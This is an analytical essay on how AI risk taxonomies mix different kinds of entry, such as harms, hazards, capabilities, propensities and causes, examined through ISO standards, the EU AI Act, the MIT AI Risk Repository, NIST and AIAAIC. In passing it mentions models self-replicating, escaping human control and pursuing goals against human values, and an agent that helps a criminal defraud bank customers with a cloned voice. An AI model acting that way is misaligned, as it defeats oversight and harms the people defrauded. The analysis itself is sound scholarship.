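# Mixed units in AI risk taxonomies: capabilities, hazards, harms and causes in one list

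## What kinds of thing can an entry in an AI risk list be?

An AI risk taxonomy lists the ways AI might do damage, sorted under headings. AI developers, regulators, standards bodies and academics write these lists, often for others to use as well. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) provides a list designed to work as a checklist, so that a safety engineer who goes through it before releasing a product is less likely to overlook something. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) aims to name harms clearly so that citizens can report them and journalists and auditors can investigate them. Both uses depend on readers knowing what kind of thing each entry is, but in many lists the kind changes from one entry to the next.

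A list of AI risks might consist of autonomous replication, fraud, misuse and opacity. All four are familiar topics in writing about AI risk, but they are different kinds of thing.

Autonomous replication means that a model copies itself onto other computers and keeps itself running without human help. As an entry in a risk list, it usually refers to an ability. Evaluators test for it by putting the model in a closed-off network with the resources it would need and watching how far it gets. A model that passes this test may still never copy itself again.

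Fraud is a loss that somebody suffers. The evidence for it comes from sources such as bank statements and police complaints, because no test of a model can show that it has happened. Misuse is something a person does, so the evidence is what the person asked the system for and what they meant to do with the answer. Opacity is a feature of a system whose outputs people, including its makers, can't explain. Engineers can test for it by getting full access to the system and trying to explain a given result. A system can be opaque even if nobody misuses it or is harmed by it.

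The same label can name different kinds of thing. "Fraud" can also mean the criminal's act, and "replication" can mean an event, when a model actually replicates itself. So a reader can't always tell from the label alone which kind of thing an entry stands for. That kind of thing is the entry's *unit*, and a list whose entries don't all have the same unit is a *mixed list*.

### Harm, hazard and risk

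Engineers had terms for much of this before anyone applied them to AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define several in *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, which they wrote for people who draft safety standards. *Harm* covers injury to people, damage to their health, and damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a "potential source of harm". A *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, and a *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm. For example, a bare live wire is a hazard. An electrician working within reach of it is in a hazardous situation, touching it is the hazardous event, and the resulting burn is the harm. If the building is locked and empty, the wire is still a hazard, but nobody is in a hazardous situation.

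*Risk*, unlike the other terms, names a quantity. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines it by two things taken together: how likely harm is, and how severe it would be. ISO/IEC Guide 51 uses almost the same wording and breaks the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. By this definition, none of the four entries is a risk. Fraud comes closest, since one can ask how likely a fraud is and how much it would cost. Opacity has no severity until someone specifies which harm it leads to.

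The AI Act's list defines neither harm nor hazard. The closest definition in the European Commission's text is that of a "serious incident", which covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of the legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The last of these goes beyond injury and damage in Guide 51's sense. (The EU's 2023 general product safety regulation does include hazard in its definition of risk, which the European Union Agency for Railways quotes in *Risk* as referring to the probability of "a hazard causing harm".) Gipiškis and colleagues widen harm further to include a "negative social development". AI lists need a wide definition of harm, such as damage or loss to people, property, the environment or society, because a narrower one would exclude a rigged election.

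Deliberate attack fits the definition of risk less well than accident does. *The Notion of Security Risk* argues that probability is the wrong notion in security, using the example of software with a flaw that lets it enter a state from which harm inevitably follows. The argument has some appeal, because a thief who knows about the flaw will use it when doing so is profitable, and past frequencies are a poor guide to when that will be. The same difficulty applies to an entry like misuse, whose likelihood depends on what somebody decides to do.

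Managers use a second vocabulary, set out in ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad, and a *risk source* as an element that can "give rise to risk", alone or with others. Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, calls this the organisational approach and contrasts it with the product-safety approach of Guide 51 and the AI Act. The two approaches can produce different lists for the same system. A bank concerned with its own objectives will list lawsuits and a damaged reputation, while a product-safety engineer will list what the customers lose. A draft European standard on AI risk management takes the product-safety approach. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

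"Hazard" and "risk source" overlap. ISO's vocabulary of risk terms, reproduced identically in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), includes the note "Hazard can be a risk source". It also defines a threat as a potential source of danger, harm or another undesirable outcome, which is hard to distinguish from a hazard. Gipiškis and colleagues treat hazard and risk source as "essentially the same concept". That seems slightly too strong, because risk source is the wider term. It includes things that matter only in combination with others, such as a tired supervisor, and, where risk can be good, sources of gain.

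"Hazard" can also refer to more than one kind of thing. In the workplace-safety standard ISO 45001, which the European Union Agency for Railways quotes in *Hazard*, hazards can include circumstances with the potential for exposure, so the word also covers hazardous situations. IEC (2013) allows people to name a hazard by either its origin or the harm they expect from it, and its examples include "toxic hazard" and "drowning hazard". In French, *risque* can mean either the hazard or the risk. A list of hazards can therefore mix origins, situations and harms even if it uses the word as the standards do.

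A *cause*, such as misuse, is the act, intention, failure or condition that starts a chain of events towards harm. Writers on AI risk mostly have criminals in mind when they refer to misuse, but ISO/IEC define reasonably foreseeable misuse as use "in a way not intended by the supplier" that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. On that definition, a student who relies on a chatbot for a medical dosage against the supplier's instructions is misusing it, even though they intend no harm.

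### Terms for the model itself

A *capability* is something a model can do, whether or not it ever does. A *propensity* is a tendency to behave in a certain way. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, lists the ability to deceive as a capability and the tendency to use such abilities harmfully as a propensity. Evaluators can look for the ability by asking a model for a convincing lie, but to find the tendency they have to see whether it lies without being asked.

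An *affordance* is something the model's setting lets it do. *The Loss of Control Playbook (2025)*, a paper about AI systems that escape human control, describes affordances as "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world", with internet access as an example. On this account, capabilities limit what a system can do, and affordances help determine how close it gets to that limit. A model with the skill to break into a bank's network can't do it from a computer with no connection, and an operator can take away a connection far more easily than a skill.

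Writers draw the line between capability and affordance in different places. *The Loss of Control Playbook* treats permission to run code as an affordance, while *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities (2025)*, a framework for governing AI agents, treats executing code as a capability. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime (2026)* counts scalability, roughly how far a system can be run in bulk, as a capability, whereas the European Commission's code of practice lists it under affordances and other sources of risk. Some of this disagreement goes away if one imagines moving a model to a different setting, because the model would keep its skill at writing code but not its permission to execute it. The Commission's code of practice makes this distinction for tools, listing the ability to use them under capabilities and access to them under affordances.

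The remaining kind is a *property*, a standing feature of a system that is neither an ability nor a tendency. Opacity is the standard example. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI (2024)* lists opaque networks among the sources of risk, which seems right because opacity doesn't harm anyone by itself, though it can keep people from noticing a fault or proving who was responsible for it.

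In its wide sense, "risk source" covers all of these. A single sentence in the AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* lists model capabilities, conditions of misuse, reliability, autonomy and access to tools as things that increase or influence systemic risk.

### One fraud, link by link

Suppose a criminal sets out to rob a bank's customers with an AI agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The agent uses a short recording of an adviser at the bank to clone the adviser's voice. It phones customers in that voice, warns them that thieves are after their savings, and talks some of them into moving the money to a "safe" account that belongs to the criminal.

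| Link in the chain | Unit | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal decides to rob the customers and sets the agent to work | Cause (misuse) | The criminal's instructions and messages |
| The model can imitate the adviser and keep up a conversation | Capability | A test with recordings and listeners |
| The model goes along with the request | Propensity | Repeated trials with similar requests |
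| The agent has a phone line and the customers' numbers | Affordance | The agent's settings and permissions |
| Customers pick up and hear a voice they trust | Hazardous situation | Call records |
| A customer approves the transfer | Hazardous event | The bank's log |
| The savings are gone | Harm | The customer's loss |

The hazard is the working agent in the criminal's hands. Opacity has no row because it doesn't cause any step in the chain, but it may be why the developer can't explain afterwards what made the model comply. The Act's term for the cloned voice is "deep fake", which covers audio as well as pictures in the European Commission's text. An entry called "deep fake" refers to an output, which comes somewhere between the capability and the hazardous situation.

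Risk has no row either. It combines the probability and the size of the loss in the last row. Some invented numbers show how the parts of Guide 51's probability combine. The agent calls 10,000 customers, and half of them answer (exposure). Of those who answer, 1% approve a transfer (the hazardous event), and the bank catches 80% of these transfers before the money leaves (avoidance). The expected number of losses is 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 10. At €5,000 each, that is €50,000. If the bank improves its checks and catches 90% of the transfers, the expected loss halves to €25,000, even though the model's capability hasn't changed.

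A *threat model* is an account of the whole chain, written before any customer has lost money. It covers who or what could cause which harm, by what steps and with which capabilities of the model. A *scenario* is one chain with the specific details filled in. The European Commission uses the term "systemic risk modelling" for specifying "pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". It avoids "threat modelling" only because that phrase has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

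A developer can use a threat model to decide what to test for and where a safeguard might break the chain. Threat models also help explain why capabilities appear on risk lists. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)*, the leading companies' safety frameworks generally include capability assessments because certain capabilities are understood to be precursors to risks. The capability is the part of the threat model that a company can measure before release, so its name easily becomes the heading. A reader who finds "voice cloning" on such a list has only the capability row of the table and must guess the others.

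### Where the analyst stops

The criminal got the phone numbers from a leak of customer records a year earlier. The leak harmed those customers on the day it happened because strangers had their private details, and some of them would have minded that even if nothing else had followed. Another thief later used the same records to open credit accounts in customers' names, which makes the leak a cause of identity theft as well. Whether an analyst describes the leak as a harm or a cause depends on where they stop tracing its consequences.

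This problem isn't limited to privacy. ISO notes that an event can itself be a risk source and that any consequence can escalate through "cascading and cumulative effects". Medical device makers have the same problem at the start of the causal chain. Their risk standard, ISO 14971, lists both electrical energy and incorrect information in manuals or displays as examples of hazards. The Johner Institute, in *Hazard and hazardous situation*, objects that wrong information can't hurt anybody directly and is only one element in a chain of causes (a nurse might misread a screen and set the wrong dose, for example). Many companies have adopted a narrower definition of hazard for that reason.

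Leone de Castris's own taxonomy has a table with separate columns for risk sources and hazards. The hazard column includes "data protection violations", although the accompanying text describes the illegitimate processing of personal data as harming a fundamental right. That placement is defensible, since a violation can harm one person and lead to trouble for another. Including "damage to property" in the same column is harder to defend, because Guide 51 defines harm to include it. Abercrombie and colleagues, who set out to list only harms, concede that telling primary, secondary and tertiary impacts apart is "trickier than first meets the eye".

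The choice of unit is still not arbitrary, because the leak has one place in the chain once an analyst has said whose loss counts and which loss is the end point. Incident reports show that analysts can separate the units this way, at least in hindsight. Under the European Commission's code, a developer who reports a serious incident must record the resulting harm and its victims, the chain of events, and a root cause analysis as separate items. An analyst of a past incident can start from an actual victim, but the author of a list of possible events has to choose the end point without one, and it is an open question whether anyone can separate the units completely.

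### One division, one principle

In traditional logic, each division of a subject into classes should follow a single principle. A bookshop with shelves marked history, chemistry, paperbacks and French breaks this rule because it divides books by subject, binding and language at once. As a result, a French paperback on the history of Rome could go on three of the shelves, and a German hardback about tax law fits on none. The owner could still use all three principles by applying them one at a time, for instance by dividing the books by subject and then splitting the history shelf by language.

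A list made up of fraud, misuse, self-replication and opacity puts some cases under several entries and others under none. The voice-cloning case belongs under both fraud and misuse, and also under opacity if the developer can't explain why the model complied. Now suppose a doctor uses a hospital's AI system exactly as its makers intended, but it recommends the wrong dose and the patient dies. Engineers trace the mistake within a day to a mislabelled record in the training data. The death fits none of the four entries, because there was no fraud, misuse or self-replication, and the system wasn't opaque in any way that mattered.

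A list that sticks to one principle can still have overlaps. On a list of harms alone, the robbed customer would appear twice if the shock also made her ill, because she suffered two harms. When the same case appears under both fraud and misuse, however, the overlap arises because the list combines answers to two different questions. Gaps are also easier to find on a list of harms, because a reader can go through the kinds of thing people could lose and see which are missing.

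How much this matters depends on what the list is for. Gipiškis and colleagues say that some of their categories overlap and that their categorization is "not intended to serve as a taxonomy", only as an aid to searching. That is reasonable for a checklist, since two entries that lead to the same danger only take an engineer a few extra minutes. Overlap is a bigger problem for someone who compares two companies' lists to learn what each company is worried about.

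## Which kinds of entry do the main shared catalogs place side by side?

The MIT AI Risk Repository combines existing catalogs, so it brings together lists that use different units. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents, put them in a public database and sorted them under common headings. They wanted a shared reference because writers on AI risk often use one name for different risks, or different names for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

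They found 17,288 records by searching academic databases and following citations. They screened 7,945 of these with software that estimates when the remaining records are unlikely to include anything relevant, read 91 in full and kept 43. Later, they added 31 more documents that experts recommended.

Their definition of an AI risk, which follows the Society for Risk Analysis, is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI. This is looser than the AI Act's definition because it doesn't require a likelihood or a severity, so almost any entry on any list meets it. The team filtered documents by unit to some extent, leaving out those that discussed the consequences of AI without specifying risks and those that discussed sources of risk only in very abstract terms. The filter can't have been strict, because they kept a document titled *Sources of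 Risk of AI Systems*.

### Why the Repository has two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues found that the documents fell into two groups. "Causal frameworks" covered how, when or why a risk might arise, while "domain frameworks" covered specific hazards and harms without going into their causes. The two were hard to combine in a single scheme because entries from one group often didn't fit under the headings of the other. The team therefore built two taxonomies and classified each risk in both where its description allowed.

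Each taxonomy began as a published framework, whose headings were changed wherever the collected risks didn't fit. The causal taxonomy started from Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous artificial intelligence* (2016), which combines two times at which an AI could become dangerous (before or after deployment) with four ways it could happen (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently), making eight paths.

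In the first round, coders replaced the heading "cause" with "actor" because "cause" was so broad that it seemed to include intent and timing as well. An outside expert then objected that "actor" lumps agents together with the tools they use, such as guns, which aren't actors, and the heading became "entity".

The finished Causal Taxonomy consists of three questions, each with three possible answers:

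- *Entity*: did a decision or action by a human bring the risk about, or one by an AI system? "Other" covers interactions between the two and unclear cases.
- *Intent*: was the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal, or an unexpected one? "Other" means that the source doesn't make this clear.
- *Timing*: does the risk occur before deployment or after it? "Other" covers both and neither.

The bank fraud in which a criminal's agent cloned an adviser's voice is easy to code as human, intentional and post-deployment. The case of the hospital patient who died of a wrong dose is harder. If a source lists the danger as "mislabelled training data", a coder would probably enter human, unintentional and pre-deployment. If another source lists it as "AI gives unsafe medical advice", the same death is coded as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. Both descriptions are accurate, but they refer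 to different steps in the events that led to the death.

The Domain Taxonomy groups 24 subdomains into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. According to the paper's summary, this taxonomy sorts risks "by their effects". The introduction says that it captures "consequent harms", and elsewhere the paper refers to "hazards and harms".

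### The 24 subdomains by unit

The table below groups the subdomains by what their labels and descriptions mainly refer to, using the units set out earlier. It shortens the longer labels.

| Unit | Subdomains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1.1 Discrimination; 2.1 Loss of privacy; 3.2 Polluted information and no shared reality; 5.2 Loss of autonomy; 6.1 Concentrated power and benefits; 6.2 Inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 Devalued human effort; 6.6 Environmental harm | People, society or the environment are worse off |
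| Cause | 4.1 Disinformation and surveillance; 4.2 Cyberattacks and weapons; 4.3 Fraud and manipulation; 5.1 Overreliance; 6.4 Competitive dynamics; 6.5 Governance failure; 7.6 Multi-agent risks | An act, failure or condition that can start a chain towards harm |
| Property | 1.3 Unequal performance across groups; 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness; 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | A standing feature of the system |
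| Capability | 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Something the system can do |
| Propensity | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | A way the system tends to behave |
| Hazard or hazardous situation | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content; 3.1 False or misleading information | An output that can hurt people, or their contact with it |
| Property and cause together | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | The weakness and its exploitation share a label |
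| Unclear | 7.5 AI welfare and rights | A subject of debate; a harm only if AI systems can be harmed |

By this count, a third of the subdomains are harms and nearly as many are causes. Some of the placements are debatable. Subdomain 5.1 includes emotional dependence on a chatbot, which many people would call a harm. The full label of 4.2 ends in "mass harm", but its description is about people using AI to make and use weapons. The label of 6.3 refers to a loss, but its description begins with AI systems "capable of creating economic or cultural value", which is a capability. Subdomain 7.2 includes capabilities that people give a system after training, so it also covers affordances. A different reader might move four or five entries, but it is hard to see how all 24 could fit in one row.

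(Anyone who cites these subdomains by number should check the version. Fraud is 4.3 in the paper and 4.2 on the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, where cyberattacks and weapons are 4.3.)

The entries closest to the start of the chain fit worst under "effects". Competitive dynamics means developers or states race each other and may release unsafe systems as a result. Governance failure means rules and oversight don't keep up. Neither is an effect of a particular AI system going wrong, though both could lead to almost any of the harms in the first row. Both appear in the domain "socioeconomic and environmental harm", next to job losses and data centres' energy use. Lack of transparency, another name for opacity, is a property of a model.

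The Domain Taxonomy's wording, "hazards and harms", arguably covers dangerous capabilities, since a model that can help design a weapon is a hazard. It perhaps covers opacity too. But an arms race between companies fits only if "hazard" means anything that might contribute to harm, and the Domain Taxonomy then loses the feature that was supposed to distinguish it from the causal one.

Domain 4 has a different problem because it repeats the Causal Taxonomy's distinction between intentional and unintentional risks. Suppose voters stay at home because they read, wrongly, that their polling station has closed. If a chatbot made the story up, the case belongs under false or misleading information (3.1), which covers what AI systems produce "inadvertently". If a campaigner used the chatbot to write it, the case belongs under disinformation (4.1). The voters lose the same thing either way, and the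 two subdomains differ in whether someone meant to mislead them. The coders marked between 82% and 89% of the entries in each of domain 4's three subdomains as intentional, which supports this reading. Gipiškis and colleagues have also criticised the Repository's two taxonomies for not cleanly separating cause from effect.

Mixed units also cause trouble when coders apply the causal questions to entries that don't describe a cause. They attributed 90% of the risks under dangerous capabilities to AI, which the taxonomy defines as "a decision or action made by an AI system", although an ability is neither a decision nor an action. The sources may have described AI systems *using* these abilities, but then the entries are about behaviour and would fit better in subdomain 7.1. The coders also chose AI for about half of the entries under lack of transparency, where it is even less clear what decision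 or action by an AI system could have caused the problem.

### Where domain 7 came from

Most of the entries about the AI system itself are in domain 7 because of how Slattery and colleagues built the taxonomy. They started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It lists 20 risks in six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Those titles already mix hazards, harms and uses, so Slattery and colleagues inherited a mixed list.

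One author then tried to sort 100 risks from the database into these six areas. The most common risks that didn't fit were failures and limitations of AI systems and their vulnerability to attack. Weidinger and colleagues had written about what language models might do to people and society, and had no category for models that fail or that nobody can explain. The team added a seventh category, "AI system capability & safety". Its first version contained AI pursuing its own goals, failure from lack of capability or robustness, lack of transparency, AI sentience and rights, and lethal autonomous weapons. Other risks broadly fit one of the six areas but none of its subcategories, so the team added race dynamics and governance failure alongside environmental damage.

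After a second batch of 100, the author coded the remaining 577 risks then in the database and showed the result to the other authors. Their comments led the team to split the subcategory about AI pursuing its own goals, which had combined how a system behaves with what it is able to do, such as persuading people or obtaining weapons. The split created subcategory 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities".

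The AI Risk Repository separates a propensity (7.1) from a capability (7.2) that had shared one label, but it keeps both in its taxonomy of effects. According to its longer description of 7.2, people with bad intentions (domain 4) or a misaligned AI system (7.1) may use these capabilities, which places 7.2 upstream of other entries in the same list.

The team set out to find a place for every risk that other people had listed, and some of those people had listed capabilities. A taxonomy with no room for capabilities would not have met that goal, so the mixture is not simply carelessness. Domain 7 is partly an accurate picture of a field in which people write about models as well as victims. The mixture becomes a problem when a reader takes all seven domains as answers to the same question.

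### The coding rules

Three authors sorted the risks, and three of their rules affect how the units come out.

Slattery and colleagues tried to code each risk as its authors presented it, without inferring what they meant. This avoids reinterpreting the sources, but it also preserves whatever unit each source used, so the team did not convert a capability into the harm it might lead to, or a harm into its likely cause.

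The team gave each risk to one coder, who discussed it with the others where that seemed useful. Earlier, when documents were being chosen, two people independently screened a sample of 23 and agreed on 21. The team report no such check for sorting risks into domains. They acknowledge that coding in duplicate would have reduced error and bias, and that nobody has yet tested whether independent users would sort new risks the same way.

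The AI Risk Repository puts each risk in one subdomain, even though it acknowledges that the domains overlap. For example, it says AI-generated disinformation is relevant to both misinformation and malicious use. The coder had to choose the "single most relevant category" for the domain, but in the Causal Taxonomy, a risk that fitted two answers to a question was coded as "Other". Readers of the database can therefore see when a risk's cause was ambiguous, but not when its domain was.

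The team could not code some entries because their sources supplied only a bare heading, such as "Governance - Regulation", without explaining how regulation was a risk. The team also found some descriptions too broad for the causal questions, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". That phrase names a harm but doesn't specify who did the damage, whether they meant to, or when.

Two of the 74 documents show how much a risk's classification depends on the unit its source uses. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, is about testing models for dangerous capabilities, and its risks fell into only two subdomains, 4.2 (cyberattacks and weapons) and 7.2 (dangerous capabilities). The harms taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues covers 13 subdomains, none in domain 7. Both documents could have been written with the bank fraud in mind. A list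 of capabilities would include it as persuasion and a list of harms as lost money, so a coder who follows the wording would file the two entries far apart.

The Repository's table lists the harms taxonomy's "privacy loss" entry under security vulnerabilities and attacks (2.2), but not under the privacy subdomain (2.1). Abercrombie and colleagues define privacy loss as exposure "through cyberattacks, doxxing, etc", and the coder probably classified it by the mention of cyberattacks. If so, the table files a harm under one of its causes.

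### Two official lists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) openly mixes units in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The volume lists twelve risks, each labelled by its "outcome, object, or source". NIST explains that some are risks *to* something and others are risks *of* or *from* something, but the list doesn't mark which label is which kind.

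*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter list with three headings. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes them as malicious use, where someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm; malfunctions, where systems fail or operate outside their intended limits; and systemic risks, the broader harms to society from widespread use. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists the eight entries under these headings.

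| Unit | NIST's generative AI list | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Environmental impacts | Labour market impacts |
| Cause | Value chain and component integration | Criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks |
| Capability | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities | None |
| Propensity | Confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods) | None |
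| Property | Harmful bias or homogenization | Reliability challenges |
| Hazard | Dangerous, violent, or hateful content; obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content | Biological and chemical risks |
| Hazardous situation or event | Human-AI configuration | Loss of control |
| Thing at stake | Data privacy; information integrity; information security; intellectual property | Human autonomy |

The last row has a new kind of entry. "Data privacy" is something people value and could lose, which NIST calls the "object" of a risk. It isn't a harm, a cause or a feature of a model. Such a label doesn't specify what might happen to the object or who might do it.

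The consequences are visible in a footnote where NIST suggests regrouping the twelve risks into technical risks, misuse by humans, and risks to society, partly following an earlier version of the international report. Data privacy appears in all three groups, which makes sense because NIST sorted them by cause and scale, while the label "data privacy" names only what is at stake. A model can leak someone's medical records by itself, a thief can extract them, and widespread use of such models can erode everyone's privacy.

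NIST's definitions reduce some of this vagueness, but they often introduce another unit. Six of the twelve describe something that has become easier, using phrases such as "eased access" or "lowered barriers". The definition of information security, for example, covers both lowered barriers to hacking and a larger "attack surface" (more places where an attacker could get in). The first is about what attackers can now do with AI, and the second is a weakness of the AI system they might attack. A company that reports progress on "information security" could mean either.

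The international report's headings are easier to remember, but they don't follow one principle either. Malicious use and malfunction are kinds of cause, whereas "systemic" mainly describes how widely the harm spreads. If criminals clone voices so often that people stop trusting the telephone, an analyst could file the case under malicious use, because each call is malicious, or under systemic risk, because the loss of trust is a broad social harm that comes from widespread use. The entries under the two cause headings are also mixed. Under malicious use, three entries are things people do and the fourth refers to kinds of agent or weapon. Under malfunctions, one entry is a general weakness (unreliability) and another is a possible event (loss of control).

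Either list can still serve as a checklist despite its mixed units, and NIST's comes with suggested actions for organisations that manage generative AI. But readers can't tell from the labels how one entry relates to another. For instance, a confabulated legal citation might also be a failure of information integrity, and would then belong under both entries.

### A list that tries to keep to harms

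Abercrombie and colleagues, by contrast, list only harms and deliberately leave out causes and risks. They define harm as any physical, psychological or other damage to third parties that results from using AI, algorithms or automation. Their taxonomy has nine types of harm: autonomy; physical; psychological; reputational; financial and business; human rights and civil liberties; societal and cultural; political and economic; and environmental. These types are divided into 69 specific harms, such as loss of life, defamation, livelihood loss and biodiversity loss.

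Listing only harms makes the earlier problem cases easier to classify. The patient who died of a wrong dose belongs under loss of life, whatever went wrong in the training data and whether or not anyone could explain the model. The list also doesn't depend on the technology, so a new type of model needs a new heading only if it hurts people in a new way. One incident can cause several harms, so the defrauded bank customer can appear under both financial loss and anxiety, and no one has to decide which is more relevant.

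Members of the working group also tested their definitions by making over 1,000 annotations of 39 real incidents. They compared their answers and rewrote definitions that people had read differently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when annotators agree completely. This is a better check than using one coder per risk, but the annotators had written the taxonomy themselves, and nobody outside the group had yet tried it.

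Even so, some of the 69 are not really harms by the taxonomy's own definition. "Increased competition" is "inappropriate or unethical use of technology to gain market share", which is an act. "Coercion/manipulation" is also an act, though its definition mentions the addiction, distress and erosion of privacy that may follow. "Over-reliance" is a belief that a system is more accurate than it is, and the harms come afterwards. The definition of "property damage" begins with "Action(s) that lead directly or indirectly to the damage". An editor could fix most of these entries by defining them as the loss and moving the act elsewhere. Over-reliance would be harder to fix, because some people would say that losing the habit of thinking for oneself is already a loss.

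The taxonomy is far more consistent in its unit than the Repository or NIST's list, but as a result it contains no information about how the harms come about. An engineer who reads "financial/earnings loss" learns nothing about what to test. Abercrombie and colleagues say they could extend the taxonomy to causes and risks, but that this would require more interpretation and further research.

### The complaint from AIAAIC

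Charlie Pownall, who co-wrote that taxonomy, runs AIAAIC, which maintains the public repository of AI incidents behind it. In March 2025 he and Maki Kanayama, a privacy lawyer who contributes to AIAAIC, published *Risks vs. Harms*, an opinion piece about the confusion they had found in other people's taxonomies. It argues that industry and academia regularly misunderstand the words "risk" and "harm", and that this can lead to misguided laws and to companies neglecting harm that is already happening.

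They give four examples. Microsoft lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. A 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell on risks to society as a whole includes "security breaches" among types of harm, alongside monetary loss and damage to reputation. A Google DeepMind paper on large language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report cites AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards.

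The Microsoft example is convincing, because a missing fail-safe is a weakness in a system and may never hurt anyone. The complaint about the misdescribed taxonomy is also fair, since that taxonomy was deliberately limited to harms. The DeepMind example is plausible, although Pownall and Kanayama don't say which paper they mean. It could well be one by Weidinger and colleagues, since three of the six areas in their taxonomy of "risks" have "harms" in the title.

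The security breach is harder to classify. Pownall and Kanayama say that a breach isn't inherently harmful but can cause harm. That is true when an intruder breaks into an empty server. But a breach that exposes private details, like the leak of customer records before the bank fraud, can be both a harm and a cause of further harm. AIAAIC's own taxonomy counts the unwarranted exposure of personal data as a harm.

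The weak part of the piece is the distinction it proposes between risks and harms. Pownall and Kanayama write that risks are negative impacts that "will occur", while harms are damage or loss that has "already occurred", so the two differ only in timing. In the standard definitions, harm is one ingredient of risk and can lie in the past or the future. NIST defines risk by probability and consequences, much as Guide 51 and the AI Act do. The bank's customers risk losing their savings next year, and that loss would be the same kind of harm that last year's victims suffered. A risk also need not occur, since NIST points out that some risks are unlikely to materialise at all.

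Their own examples don't fit the time-based definition either. Microsoft's inadequate fail-safe exists today, and last month's security breach is in the past. If timing separated harms from risks, both would be closer to harms than to risks. "Inadequate fail-safes" doesn't belong in a list of harms because it refers to a weakness rather than a loss. So the complaint is sound as a complaint about mixed units, and it doesn't need the time-based definition.

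Pownall's earlier work, the AIAAIC taxonomy, also does not restrict harms to past events. Annotators mark each harm in an incident as "actual" if the reports state that it has happened, or "potential" if they suggest that it is reasonably likely to happen. These labels are more useful than the later distinction between risks and harms because they record what the damage is separately from whether it has happened.

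The distinction between actual and potential harm is still worth drawing, because a regulator who has to decide between compensating victims and preventing a future accident needs it. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls events that cause actual harm "AI incidents" and potentially dangerous events "AI hazards".

Pownall and Kanayama's reason is political. They suspect that companies prefer the word "risk" because it makes real damage sound speculative. They offer no evidence about companies' motives, and the catalogs don't support the idea that "risk" by itself implies speculation. NIST limited its twelve risks to those with existing empirical evidence. Weidinger and colleagues marked ten of their 20 risks as "observed" and the other ten as "anticipated".

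## How did the EU Code of Practice separate types of risk from their sources?

The European Commission's code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models went through three public drafts before the final text of July 2025. During that process, one entry moved from the list of systemic risks to a list of things that give rise to such risks. Published notes cover many of the changes, so a reader can follow how the mixed list was corrected and where the corrections stopped.

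The AI Act called for this kind of separation before drafting of the code began. The European Commission's AI Office notes in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that, under Article 56, the code should identify the "type and nature" of systemic risks, "including their sources".

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk by both its cause and its effects. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they damage, or could foreseeably damage, people's health, safety or fundamental rights, public security, or society at large. A developer therefore can't tell whether a harm counts without knowing which capability leads to it. If criminals can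 clone a bank adviser's voice with a cheap older tool, the resulting fraud probably isn't a systemic risk under this definition, even if customers lose a lot of money.

### Six types of risk

The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Their first draft came out on 14 November 2024, with two weeks for comments, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).

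The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists the types, nature and sources of systemic risk separately. The six types are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated use of models for AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

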